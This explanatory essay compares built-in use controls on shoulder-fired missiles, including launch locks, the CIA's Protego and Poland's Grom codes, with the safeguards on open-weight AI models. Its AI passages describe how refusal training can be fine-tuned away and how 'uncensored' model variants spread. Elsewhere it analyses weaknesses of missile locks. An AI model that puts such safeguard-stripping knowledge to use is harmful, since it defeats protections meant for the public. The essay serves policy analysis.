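# Can technical use controls limit misuse of capable systems after they spread? Shoulder-fired missiles and open AI models

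## What a use control is, and how missiles and AI models spread

A technical use control is a built-in feature that restricts when or where a system can be used, or requires a key or code to use it. A car immobiliser, for example, stops the engine from starting without the right key. The best-known military example is the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code.

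Such controls matter most for systems that their makers no longer control. Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, known in the military as man-portable air-defence systems (MANPADS), have been spreading for half a century. They can hit low-flying aircraft, and rebels, militias and terrorist groups now have several thousand of them. Some AI models have begun to spread too, because their developers publish them for anyone to download. Neither the missiles nor the models can easily be recalled, so much depends on whatever protection is built into them. The comparison has an obvious weakness, since missiles are scarce, factory-made objects and models are files that can be copied.

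### Where a use control fits

The definition of a use control comes from Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015), a briefing on shoulder-fired missiles from a research centre in Geneva. It covers any device that prevents or limits a launch based on the time, the location, or the absence of a required device or code. For example, a missile might stop working a month after its last authorisation or outside a certain region, or it might not fire until the operator types in a number.

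Other ways of protecting aircraft act earlier or later than a use control. Export controls determine which governments may buy the missiles and on what terms. Secure storage protects those governments' missiles from theft through guards, regular counts and separate stores for missiles and triggers. Once a missile is in the air, aircraft can use flares or lasers to mislead its heat seeker. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* cites studies putting the cost of these defences at $1 million to $4 million per aircraft.

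A use control applies after a weapon has reached the wrong hands but before anyone has fired it. Zeigler, Hou and colleagues list use controls among the ways to prevent a missile's use, along with flight restrictions and airport surveys, in *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 RAND Corporation study for the US State Department. A use control stays with the missile wherever it goes, whereas those other measures protect a particular route or airport.

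With a use control, the rightful user needs permission too. In its simplest form, a permissive action link consists of two tamper-proof boxes. One sits deep inside the weapon and decrypts data. The other holds the encrypted data that the weapon needs to work, and releases it only after receiving a code, a key or some other signal. Neither box works without the other. Somebody therefore has to issue the codes, change them, carry them to the right unit and cancel them when the unit moves on. The people, equipment and codes needed to grant, renew and withdraw permission make up the authorisation chain, and the Small Arms Survey briefing suggests that the policy for running it might be harder to get right than the electronics. If a government buys locked missiles abroad and the seller also delivers the equipment that renews permission, a thief can steal both together. If the seller keeps that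 equipment, the buyer's air defence depends on the seller's willingness to renew permission.

### The parts of a missile system

A shoulder-fired system has three parts that matter for a lock. The missile comes in a single-use launch tube. It is usually 1.5 to 1.8 metres long and weighs 15 to 18 kilograms, and most models home in on the aircraft's heat.

The gripstock is the reusable trigger unit that attaches to the tube. According to Zeigler and colleagues, it is typically the only part that survives a launch, and it generally fits only one type of missile.

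The battery coolant unit is the single-use part that powers the missile before launch and, in later models, cools its seeker. It can sit inactive for decades. Once the operator activates it, it supplies power for 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the model (45 seconds in the American Stinger).

To launch a shoulder-fired missile, the operator aims at the aircraft and starts the battery coolant unit. A tone signals that the seeker has picked up the target. The operator then squeezes the trigger, a small motor throws the missile clear of the tube, and a larger one ignites at a safe distance. After that, the missile steers itself. Stinger operators train to complete the whole sequence in about ten seconds. Some operators also carry an accessory that queries the aircraft's transponder and sounds a tone if the reply is friendly. This is the closest thing to a check on these weapons, but it only advises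 the operator and doesn't prevent the missile from firing.

This sequence limits how any lock can work. A soldier facing an attacking jet cannot wait half a minute for clearance, so the lock has to open within seconds or be unlocked in advance. The system also has no electricity until the battery coolant unit starts, so a clock or satellite receiver would need its own power source.

The lock can go in the gripstock, the missile or the battery coolant unit. A lock in the gripstock controls every missile fired from it, but fails if the holder can find an unlocked gripstock of the same type. A lock in the missile or the battery coolant unit controls only one shot, so the manufacturer has to fit one to every unit. Complete sets can be hard to obtain. *Persistent Perils* (Schroeder, 2024), a survey of illicit missiles in the Middle East and North Africa, found that nearly half the documented cases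 involved incomplete systems.

### How many missiles there are, and how armed groups get them

Manufacturers have made about a million shoulder-fired missiles since the 1960s. The US government estimated in the early 2000s that as many as 750,000 remained, but nobody knows how many still work. IFALPA's *MANPADS* (2026), a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports that more than 100 countries have them in their arsenals.

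Since 1975, shoulder-fired missiles have hit more than 60 civil aircraft and killed over 1,000 people. That count comes from Zeigler and colleagues, and the pilots' federation still relies on it. Nearly two thirds of the incidents happened in Africa, and most were in the 1980s and 1990s, in or near civil wars. The attack with the gravest consequences brought down the plane carrying the presidents of Rwanda and Burundi in April 1994 and set off the Rwandan genocide.

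Missile attacks on civil aircraft have declined more recently. *Arsenal Upgrades* (Schroeder 2026), a study of the missiles in Sudan's civil war, counts 18 years without a successful one. The decline coincided with an international campaign that destroyed tens of thousands of surplus missiles, improved security at depots and tightened exports. Locks can hardly explain it, since the Small Arms Survey still described them as largely theoretical in 2017.

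Nearly all the missiles are in state arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *Countering the MANPADS Threat* (2007) cites a US intelligence estimate that 5,000 to 7,000 were outside state control in 2004, about one per cent of the total. Still, the RAND study listed 57 armed groups with confirmed or suspected stocks, and the Small Arms Survey collected 406 reports of illicit possession or transfer, from 32 countries and territories, between 2011 and 2021.

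Missiles reach armed groups through diversion, which is the passing of a weapon from its authorised holder to someone else by theft, loss, capture or unauthorised transfer. Schroeder concludes in the 2026 study that armed groups with missiles have mostly either received them as military aid from a government or taken them by overrunning a government's depots.

Governments have long supplied shoulder-fired missiles to armed groups. Libya supplied the Irish Republican Army and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine in the 1970s and 1980s, and the United States shipped Stingers to Afghan rebels. Foreign governments are still the main source of advanced missiles for armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa, and evidence in Schroeder's 2024 survey suggests that Iran is the supplier with the widest reach.

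Many missiles tend to be looted at once when a well-armed regime falls. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, looters carried off many of the estimated 5,000 missiles in the country's depots. US analysts then tripled their estimate of the number of missiles on the world's black market, to 6,000, Schroeder reported in *Global efforts to control MANPADS* (2007). In 2011 rebels looted the depots of Libya, which had the largest stockpile of any country that did not make the missiles itself.

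Smaller numbers have moved through bribery, black-market sales and forged paperwork. In the mid-1990s, 100 Bulgarian missiles reached UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, through false certificates. Groups also lose missiles to one another or pass them on, but few other groups gain missiles this way, and most of those that do are in the same region.

A lock would do more to prevent misuse when missiles are looted from a depot than when a sponsor supplies them, which are the two main routes. The state that owned the looted missiles does not want the looters to fire them, and if the codes are kept elsewhere, the missiles stay unusable. A sponsor wants its client to fire the missiles and can hand over the codes with them. In that case a lock can only limit later use, after the war ends or the client sells the missiles, and only if the permission to fire them expires.

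### AI models that anyone can download

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can screen requests, cut off a customer, repair a fault or retire the model.

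All of that is lost with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that users can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely and that the developer cannot recall them. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code, which someone would need to rebuild the model from scratch but not to misuse it.

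Developers can attach a licence to a model that forbids certain uses. This is roughly like the end-use promise in an arms contract, and about as hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

The usual safeguard inside the file is refusal training. A model first learns chemistry and programming from a large body of text. Refusal training then adjusts the weights so that the model declines harmful requests, such as one for help with a weapon, but it doesn't remove the underlying ability.

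Ordinary users adapt a model to customer service or legal work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the refusals, so anyone with the file can train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues say this takes few resources. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident and that standard tests often miss the damage. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity to remove a safeguard. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to do this while keeping the model useful.

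Most people who want an unrestricted model can use one that somebody else has already tampered with. A later opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, points to thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, the main public library for such files. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had held back in July 2025 for extra safety tests. The same three writers acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but those models were much weaker than today's.

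As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on 16 October in its running series *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model. It matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the gap averaged four months between January and late May.

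*How far behind are open models*, an undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities. If the lag holds, anything a closed model can do today will be possible with a downloadable model within a year, and probably sooner.

Copying a model is much easier than running it. The Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive but far exceeds the working memory of an ordinary computer. Hardware therefore still limits who can run models, at least the largest ones.

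### Who must be stopped, and how often

Whether a use control works depends first on who it has to stop. For missiles, that could be anyone from a looter with no technical help to a militia that has its own workshop or a government sponsor. For AI models, it could be anyone from a curious amateur to a funded team with experience in training models.

It also depends on what these people have to defeat. On a missile, that may be a keypad, a timer or a battery that runs out. In an AI model, it may be trained refusals or a lack of dangerous knowledge. The control may also be in the hardware that runs the model. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner. Attestation is a cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a machine is running. Together they could, in principle, tie a model to approved machines.

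The last question is whether someone must defeat the control once or on every unit. People have to break a missile lock on each missile separately. The trick may spread, but each missile still needs a person with the parts and skill to repeat it, so a lock can be worth having even if a good workshop can break it. With public model weights, one person can strip the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download, so the safeguards have to hold against the most skilled person who is willing to share.

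## The 2003 commitment to launch locks and the designs proposed for it

On 28 November 2002, attackers in Mombasa, Kenya, launched two shoulder-fired missiles at an Israeli airliner as it left the airport, and narrowly missed. Schroeder describes the attack as a turning point in efforts to control these weapons. About a year later, governments agreed in writing to build launch locks into new ones.

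The agreement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and includes more than half of the countries that make shoulder-fired missiles. In December 2003, its members expanded the export rules they had adopted for these missiles in 2000. Under a new paragraph, 3.4, reprinted in the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Man-Portable Air Defence Systems (MANPADS) Information Kit*, producer countries "will implement technical performance and/or launch control features" in newly designed missiles "as such technologies become available to them". These features should not make the missile less effective for "the legal user".

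Six months earlier, the leaders of the Group of Eight (G8) industrial powers had agreed at their Evian summit only to examine whether such features were feasible. The Wassenaar text went further, at least in its wording. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum that also includes North American and Central Asian states, adopted the same paragraph and kept it when it updated its rules (OSCE, 2008). The Organization of American States left the paragraph out of its own version of the rules.

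### How the wording let producers wait

Each qualification in paragraph 3.4 gave producers a reason to delay. The commitment covers only newly designed missiles, so factories can keep making older models without locks. According to the Small Arms Survey's 2015 briefing, most producing countries, including the United States, had introduced no new model since 2003. The paragraph also does not cover existing stock. The missiles fired at Mombasa were 24 years old, and a missile fitted with a lock in 2003 would not reach that age until 2027.

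The phrase about available technology doesn't oblige anyone to develop a lock. If no government pays for the work, the technology never becomes available and nobody has broken the agreement. The agreement also sets no deadline. Governments can use the condition about effectiveness to reject almost any design, because every lock adds a step or a part that might fail in combat.

No one can press states to keep the commitment. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2012) leaves members to apply its guidelines through their own laws and policies. Members promise to exchange information and review progress regularly, but Schroeder pointed out in 2007 that Wassenaar and the other bodies lack the mandate, staff and money to check compliance. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan made shoulder-fired missiles and belonged to none of the bodies that negotiated the rules.

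The same rules are much more exact about storage. An importing state should count its missiles every month, watch the stores around the clock and keep missiles apart from gripstocks where the design allows. Some governments did more than the rules required. In 2003 the US Defense Department began inspecting all exported Stingers each year, up from 5 per cent. Inspections take money and staff time but don't change the weapon, which may be why governments accepted them more readily than locks.

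Schroeder wrote in 2007 that launch controls were still "drawing-board concepts", and Fortune (2016) reported that no missile was publicly known to have them. However, at least two locks were built, one in Poland and one for the CIA. Meanwhile, official advice turned to tracing missiles. The OSCE's *Best Practice Guide on National Procedures for Stockpile Management, Security and Destruction* (2021) suggests that producers add invisible markings and radio tags, which help track a missile but don't stop anyone from firing it.

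### Keys, codes and missing data

In the 2015 briefing for the Small Arms Survey, Gregory Tarr examined the possible designs, using the American Stinger as his example. The simplest add a mechanical key, a keypad, or an electronic token that plugs in or communicates by radio. Any of these would enable the missile for a set period, after which it would stop working until someone renewed the permission.

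Sherman (2003), a former US arms-control official, had already promoted such a device, the "controllable enabler", in *The Real Terrorist Missile Threat, and What Can be Done About It*. Schroeder argues that an expiring code would hurt the black market as well as the end user. Traffickers are unlikely to spend tens of thousands of dollars on goods that may be useless a week later, and terrorists are unlikely to plan an attack around a weapon that may stop working before the attack. This argument holds only if buyers can't easily get an unlocked missile instead, and for many years most missiles in circulation would be unlocked.

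If a lock only waits for a yes-or-no signal, the missile already contains everything it needs to fly, and a thief who bypasses the lock has a working weapon. Tarr therefore prefers a lock that withholds data the missile needs. The permissive action link works this way, with one box inside the weapon decrypting what a second box supplies.

On a Stinger, the missing data might be the table that matches steering commands to the fins, the settings that govern how strongly the missile corrects its course, or the rules for detonating near a target. Without this data, a thief who bypasses the check has a missile that cannot find or damage its target properly.

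The designer still has to protect the boxes themselves. Tarr's options include cases that open only with special tools, hard resin around the circuits, parts that crumble if someone takes them apart the wrong way, and software that erases itself.

To Tarr's knowledge, no unauthorised user has ever detonated a nuclear weapon. That is encouraging, but the locks are only part of the reason, because guards and strict accounting also protect those weapons. Users of nuclear weapons also do not need to unlock them within seconds of seeing an aircraft, as users of shoulder-fired missiles might.

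Designers also have to decide where to put the lock. A lock inside the missile would sit close to the guidance system, but it would take up scarce space, might upset the weight and balance, and would require more expensive testing. Tarr thinks the gripstock is a better place on newer Stingers because it already loads software into the missile. If permission was missing, the gripstock could load faulty guidance instructions instead. The operator might carry the permission in a wireless fob or a wristband, though a thief could take the fob along with the missile.

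The friend-or-foe interrogator, the belt-worn accessory that queries an aircraft's transponder, has a practical advantage because soldiers already take it back to headquarters to recharge it and load new secret codes, which are valid for only a few days. They could load a new "valid until" date on the same visit, and the interrogator would pass the date to the gripstock when the operator connected the two. After that date the missile wouldn't fire.

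This would add little to the soldiers' routine, but it would mean significant changes to the gripstock's electronics. Soldiers can currently fire the missile without the interrogator, so engineers would have to make the gripstock require it. The gripstock would also need the correct date, but it has no power of its own to run a clock.

### A satellite fix can take longer than the battery lasts

Some proposals use a satellite receiver to disable the missile outside a permitted area, but a receiver fresh out of storage would take too long to find its position. It has no information about the satellites, so it must first download the almanac, a catalogue of their orbits and identities. The Small Arms Survey briefing puts the first position fix from this "cold" state at about 15 minutes, which is 20 times as long as the 45 seconds of power from a Stinger's battery coolant unit.

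A receiver in daily use is "warm", meaning that it has stored the almanac and its approximate location and needs only fresh orbital data, which the satellites repeat every 30 seconds. A 30-second wait leaves 15 of the battery's 45 seconds for the launch sequence, which in theory is just enough because trained crews complete it in ten. In combat, however, a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres during that wait, nearly the Stinger's maximum range of 8 kilometres.

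A receiver gives a position almost at once only if it is already running. To keep it running, the missile would need a second battery that somebody would have to charge and inspect, but the makers designed these weapons to sit in storage for years with little or no maintenance.

The 15-minute figure comes from a 1996 specification, and newer receivers may well start faster. But the 30-second wait depends on how often the satellites repeat their data, so a faster chip alone would not remove it.

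Tarr works around this by using only the satellites' time signal, which is the same from every satellite and can be read without the almanac. He puts the delay at less than a millisecond, and even a second or two would be acceptable. The lock compares the time with a stored "valid until" date and unlocks the missile if that date has not passed.

Technicians would check the missile's location every few days, when they renewed its permission at a field depot. Because the lock would no longer check location at launch, a missile smuggled abroad would keep working until its permission expired. It would then stop, because nobody there could renew it. Even this simpler receiver might make the missile less reliable.

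Tarr also considers a special permission code that the satellites would broadcast only while over authorised areas. He concedes that changing the navigation signal this way would be technically and politically difficult.

### RAND's design for a guided mortar

A satellite lock makes more sense on a weapon that already needs satellite navigation. In *Stealing the Sword* (2007), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, James Bonomo and four colleagues took shoulder-fired missiles as the known example of an advanced weapon in terrorist hands and looked for other weapons that terrorists might use next. They considered sniper rifles, infantry weapons, anti-tank missiles, mines that attach to ships, and mortars. They found both a serious enough threat and a practical way to build in a lock only for satellite-guided mortars.

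The mortar round is inert until just before firing, so it can't keep track of time or place. In the RAND design, the launcher supplies both. The launcher and the round exchange coded messages, and the round can use the encrypted military satellite signal only if the date and location fall within permitted limits. Without authorisation, the round still flies, but as an ordinary unguided shell.

The lock would take away the new capability, precision, and leave a thief with a weapon no more dangerous than the mortars that armed groups already have. Anyone who disabled the receiver to defeat the lock would also lose the guidance. Heat-seeking shoulder-fired missiles don't use satellite navigation to reach their targets, so a satellite lock would be an extra part that they could work without, unless it also withheld data they need.

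Bonomo's team thought the lock only had to stop individuals and armed groups with limited outside support. They saw no need for it to resist a national laboratory, because a group with that kind of backing could probably make a similar weapon itself. They also wanted each weapon to have separate protection, so that breaking one lock would not open the rest.

They also argued for acting soon, because locks added to a finished design are easier to get around and the guided mortar they had in mind was not yet in development. They expected this opportunity to close within a few years and urged the US government to start talks with the other producers and commission a detailed technical study.

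### Who renews the permission

All these locks depend on an authorisation chain. A soldier might renew permission just by opening a panel and entering a code, but managing the codes takes much more work, judging by the locks on nuclear weapons. Although a code management system that the United States developed in about 1995 simplified the work of the people handling those weapons, it required 14 custom tools, nine software and five hardware, according to the Small Arms Survey briefing.

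Someone must then decide how long permission lasts. If thefts are equally likely on any day, a stolen missile will on average have half its permission period left, which is six months with yearly renewal, about two weeks with monthly and three or four days with weekly. Shorter periods require more trips to the depot and make it more likely that a unit will be unable to fire its missiles when aircraft appear.

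RAND proposed keeping weapons disabled in storage and enabling them only when they move forward for combat or training. Missiles looted from a depot would therefore be disabled, but a missile lost at the front would remain usable until its permission expired.

Designers also have to choose what happens after someone enters a wrong code. Tarr considers a missile that destroys itself after repeated errors. This would stop a thief from trying codes indefinitely, but an army could also lose a missile whenever a soldier made mistakes under pressure.

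Importing governments have particular reason to object, since a seller that keeps the reset equipment could refuse to renew permission during a war. They can look for an unlocked missile from another producer, so the first exporter to fit locks risks losing sales. Experts who spoke to De Luce (2011) for *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* also expected few defence companies to welcome a vulnerable link in their products.

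The RAND team traced the conflict to two risks. Soldiers bear the risk that a locked weapon will fail when they need it, while people outside the military bear most of the risk that someone will steal an unlocked weapon and use it. Armies have a large say in what their weapons must do, and they would understandably give more weight to the risk of failure. Paragraph 3.4 reinforces that preference by protecting the legal user's effectiveness and setting no minimum level of security.

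### Cordesman's plan for Syria and the doubts about it

In 2012, Syrian rebels were under attack from government aircraft, and the Obama administration refused to arm them, partly for fear that terrorists would get the weapons. Anthony Cordesman, a former Pentagon official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought launch locks could reduce that risk.

In *A Technological Fix for Safely Arming Syria's Rebels*, Cordesman (2012) proposed a chip that would read the weapon's location and disable it in the wrong area. A clock would shut the weapon down on a set date unless someone entered a code. Approved rebels would have to keep entering new codes. The weapon would also disable itself near American, allied or civil aircraft, and it might work only with a code tied to the presence of an American or allied adviser.

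Cordesman argued that all this could fit into small, cheap electronics, and pointed to pocket cameras with satellite positioning. But cameras don't face the same timing problem, because a photographer can wait for a satellite fix and the battery lasts for hours.

Anne-Marie Slaughter, who had recently left the State Department, supported the plan. She told Chalian (2012) that a location lock would give much more certainty that rebels' missiles would not bring down an American airliner elsewhere (*Could New Technology Cut Risk of Giving Syrian Rebels Anti-Aircraft Missiles?*). Cordesman himself told Chalian that the controls would need thorough testing. He thought engineers could quickly produce a code lock and a power supply with a limited life, but that more sophisticated devices would take longer.

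Aram Nerguizian, from the same think tank as Cordesman, was unconvinced. The Small Arms Survey briefing quotes his prediction that people who obtained such weapons would soon disable the chips or deceive them with false signals. Vincent Tedesco, a retired colonel who had commanded Stinger units, also expected others to reverse-engineer and undo any modification. Robert Drolet, who had managed the Army's Stinger programme in the late 1980s, accepted that a satellite lock was probably possible. But he objected that it would be costly, that the war might end before it was ready, and that if it failed, the most effective missile of its kind would spread.

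None of them had a working lock to test, so they were arguing from general experience. The sceptics' case is strong against a chip that only checks the location and gives a yes or no. It is weaker against a lock that withholds guidance data, because disabling the chip would not supply that data.

A skilled individual, with help from other enthusiasts, defeated the protection on Microsoft's Xbox games console. RAND's team concluded from this case that hardware mistakes can undo a lock even when its encryption is sound.

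In RAND's *International Cooperation Needed to Keep Terrorists from Gaining Advanced Weapons* (2007), Bonomo conceded that terrorists might eventually overcome the controls, but thought the effort and the unreliability of the resulting weapon should deter them. That is plausible for a terrorist cell that has one chance at an airliner and could use a bomb instead, but less so for rebels under daily air attack, who have every reason to keep trying and may accept a missile that often fails.

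Giving locked weapons to rebels also puts the lock's design at risk. During the war in Libya in 2011, David Lindahl of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told De Luce that adversaries might eventually get hold of such weapons and uncover their design secrets. If many missiles shared one lock design, the capture of a single missile could weaken the protection on all of them.

### Smaller warheads and more selective seekers

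One change that would protect airliners without any codes or renewals is to put less explosive in the missile's warhead. A Stinger often can't do enough structural damage to bring down a large airliner, and some crews have landed safely after a missile destroyed an engine. Less explosive would make survival more likely. The impact alone would still do harm, since a 10-kilogram missile at twice the speed of sound carries about 2.4 megajoules of energy, but the explosive releases much more.

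Carrying less explosive would make the missile less effective for the army that uses it as intended. Many modern warheads damage an aircraft by detonating near it, without a direct hit, and a smaller charge would have to detonate closer to do the same damage.

The Small Arms Survey briefing also suggests a seeker that does not target airliners. The newest seekers form a full image of the target, and software could compare that image with the shapes of commercial aircraft. A simpler version would change the target profiles stored in a programmable missile so that it would not fire at large, multi-engine aircraft accelerating and climbing after take-off, when airliners are most exposed.

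This kind of control works the same way for every user. No one has to renew it, and there is no code for a sponsor to hand over with the missile. But military transport aircraft are also large, have several engines and climb after take-off, so an army couldn't use the missile against some legitimate targets. The seeker wouldn't protect helicopters or fighter jets, so it would suit a government that wanted to arm rebels against an air force while sparing airliners.

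Tarr argued for changing the missile partly because protecting aircraft is expensive. The US Department of Homeland Security estimated that installing, operating and maintaining defences on just over 3,600 American airliners would cost $43 billion over 20 years, or about $12 million each. Tarr gave no matching estimate for locks or new seekers, so he did not show that changing the missile would be cheaper. Changes to future missiles also would not help with those already in circulation. Tarr doubted that technology could have done much about the hundreds of older missiles that looters took from government depots in Libya and Syria, and he still wanted governments to destroy obsolete and poorly guarded stocks.

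## Two locks that were built, the CIA's Protego and Poland's Grom codes

In 2007 Poland sold Georgia 100 shoulder-fired missiles. The Polish government says missiles of this type need an individual code to start. Several years later the CIA was keeping files on a more ambitious lock called Protego, which would let a missile fire only inside a set area and during a set period. Neither government announced its lock. Protego became public through a leak in 2017, and the Polish codes were revealed in 2021 in an endnote to a report on the war in eastern Ukraine. The Small Arms Survey described launch locks as largely theoretical in 2017, but armies may already have had missiles with such locks for ten years.

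### WikiLeaks took Protego for an aircraft weapon

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish Vault 7, thousands of CIA files mostly about tools for breaking into phones, computers and televisions. The last release, on 7 September, instead consisted of four secret documents about a missile control system and 37 manuals for commercial microchips. According to WikiLeaks' *Vault 7* (2017), the arms company Raytheon had developed the system and the project ran from 2014 to 2015. WikiLeaks found no explanation of why the files were among the agency's hacking projects.

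WikiLeaks suspected that Protego was an assassination module for a satellite-guided missile, carried on an aircraft from Pratt & Whitney. Jos Wetzels, a Dutch security researcher who blogs as samvartaka, disagreed within a day. WikiLeaks seems to have inferred the aircraft from the letters "PWA" in the build instructions. But Pratt & Whitney makes engines, and an engine would be an odd place to put missile electronics. In slides for a 2019 talk, Wetzels proposed that "PWA" stood for "printed wiring assembly", a circuit board with its components attached, which would explain why the documents place the chips "on" it.

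The other terms in the documents fit a shoulder-fired missile much better than one launched from an aircraft. The documents mention a gripstock, a battery coolant unit that someone inserts, and a suitcase with indicator lights. One connection carries an audio signal and a tracking signal, which matches the tone an operator hears when the seeker picks up a target. Raytheon also makes the Stinger, which is shoulder-fired.

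Wetzels also drew some support from the code names. "Protego" is a shielding spell in the Harry Potter books, and a related system in the documents, Devil Snare, shares its name with a plant that traps people. Code names are weak evidence, but the gripstock and the battery coolant unit are hard to explain if Protego was not meant for a shoulder-fired missile. The evidence that it was is therefore quite strong, though the evidence about who was supposed to receive it is much weaker.

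### Three controllers and one switch

Protego divides the lock among three small controllers. One is in the collar that holds the missile before launch, one in the launch tube and one in the missile. They pass encrypted messages along this chain, and Wetzels deduced that all three hold the same secret key, which differs from weapon to weapon.

The controller in the collar receives three yes-or-no signals, which indicate whether the weapon is inside its permitted area, has a valid satellite signal, and is still within its operating period. If all three are positive and the operator has inserted the battery coolant unit, the collar sends an encrypted message through the tube to the missile, where it closes a normally open switch. Until the switch closes, the seeker's signal doesn't reach the gripstock, so the operator cannot lock on to a target. Once it closes, the launch goes ahead as it would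 with any other missile.

This is close to what Cordesman had proposed for Syria in 2012. It may also avoid the delay in getting a satellite fix that worried Tarr. Protego's commands include turning batteries on and off, so the lock apparently had its own power and could have found its position well before an aircraft appeared. Indicator lights would show the crew that the weapon was ready before they ran out to engage a target.

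The drawback is that somebody has to keep those batteries charged. Protego erases its keys when a battery runs low, and without them the controllers can no longer exchange the message that closes the switch. It also erases the keys if it detects signs of tampering, if the missile is removed from its tube, if the missile leaves the permitted area after entering it, or when the operating period ends.

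The condition "after having once been inside it" allows the weapon to travel to the war zone from somewhere else without being disabled. Once it has arrived, leaving the zone disables it. A trafficker who carried it over a border could not make it work again by bringing it back. Technicians with the right equipment would have to restore it.

That equipment is a separate programming box with a display, which switches the weapon between factory testing, storage and what the documents call tactical mode. Wetzels used this to sketch how an operation might run. Technicians would load the keys, put the missile into storage mode and ship it to a site in or near the war zone. Staff there would set the area and dates, switch it to tactical mode and hand it to a group that the CIA does not fully trust. If the group hadn't fired the missile before the period ended, it would return it to be checked and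 reset. The weapon also seems to keep a log of events, which could show whether anyone had tampered with it.

This authorisation chain keeps the supplier in control throughout, but it would make the missiles less reliable for a rebel group. An enemy could stop them from firing by blocking satellite reception over the front. A government worried about airliners would consider this the safe way to fail, but it would leave people under air attack without working missiles when they most needed them.

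### The weaknesses that Wetzels inferred

In Wetzels's reconstruction, Protego only interrupts a signal and doesn't withhold any data the missile needs, which makes it the kind of lock Tarr advised against. Wetzels thought this might be Protego's most serious problem, but he didn't know whether the missile's own signals had further protection or how hard it would be to interfere with the switch.

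Another weakness concerns maintenance, because technicians need a way to bring a weapon back into service after it has erased its keys. The build instructions refer to a maintenance key that is the same in every Protego system, and Wetzels concluded that anyone who recovered it from one missile might be able to use it on others. RAND's team had wanted the designers of guided mortars to avoid this risk.

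Wetzels also saw no sign that the controllers check whether their software is genuine. He thought they probably relied on civilian satellite signals, which are easier to interfere with than the encrypted military ones RAND had in mind. The chips were cheap commercial parts, one intended for controlling motors, and offered limited protection for secrets. A covert programme might still prefer them, since ordinary parts are easier to disown if someone finds them.

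Wetzels identified these weaknesses from a handful of diagrams and some build instructions, without testing a device. The abstract of the 2019 talk, *Harry Potter and the Not-So-Smart Proxy War*, describes them as hypothetical. An attacker would probably have to sacrifice at least one missile to study the lock, working close to a live warhead. That would deter many small groups, but a state that had captured a few missiles could easily spare one.

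### Syria made such a lock attractive

The Protego files date from the same period as Timber Sycamore, the CIA's programme to arm Syrian rebels. The programme supposedly excluded shoulder-fired missiles, although according to some reports American-supplied ones reached Syria anyway. The long-standing fear that terrorists would get the missiles now extended to Islamic State.

According to a press report that Wetzels quotes in the blog post, officials hinted that they might supply the missiles after all if technical controls limited where they would work. The reporter found no evidence that American engineers had worked out either the location lock or the time limit, but acknowledged that the CIA might have done so in secret. If Wetzels is right, the CIA had at least made a serious attempt.

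The CIA reportedly used a cruder method for anti-tank missiles, requiring groups in Syria to send video of each launch before they received more, according to The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use*. This method needs no electronics, but it works only while the group wants more missiles and the CIA keeps supplying them. Even then, a group that sells a missile loses only its replacement. Protego's time and location limits would have kept working after the relationship broke down.

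The link to Syria remains a guess. According to Wetzels, no document names a country or a rebel group, and in 2017 he called the whole reading "wild speculation". By 2019 he was more confident about the type of weapon but still could not establish whether, where or when anyone had used the system. The Business Standard's *CIA devised way to restrict missiles given to allies* reports that outside experts who reviewed the analysis found it plausible and that the CIA declined to comment.

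Protego may never have been built. The documents contain step-by-step instructions for loading software and a numbering scheme for the keys, which suggests that Raytheon had at least prototypes. But there is no confirmed sighting of a missile with Protego inside, so Protego offers no evidence about how well such a lock works against a thief.

### Poland's codes and the missiles sold to Georgia

The evidence for the Polish lock is much stronger, because it comes from the government that licensed the export. On 27 September 2018, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons in war zones, examined parts of a Polish missile system called the Grom at Horodok in Ukraine: a gripstock and two launch tubes, one with a missile still inside. Ukrainian forces had recovered them from Russian-backed fighters after a battle in 2014 or 2015. The Small Arms Survey counts these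 seizures as the first documented illicit acquisition of Grom missiles, according to The War Zone's *Illicit Trade Of Chinese Shoulder-Fired Surface-To-Air Missiles Increasing*.

The investigators sent the serial numbers to the Polish government, which replied within four weeks. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the War in Ukraine* (2021) reports that all three pieces came from a delivery of 100 missiles and 16 gripstocks to the Georgian defence ministry, under an agreement from late 2007. In its replies about the two tubes, the Polish government added that Groms have "individual starting codes" to prevent unauthorised use.

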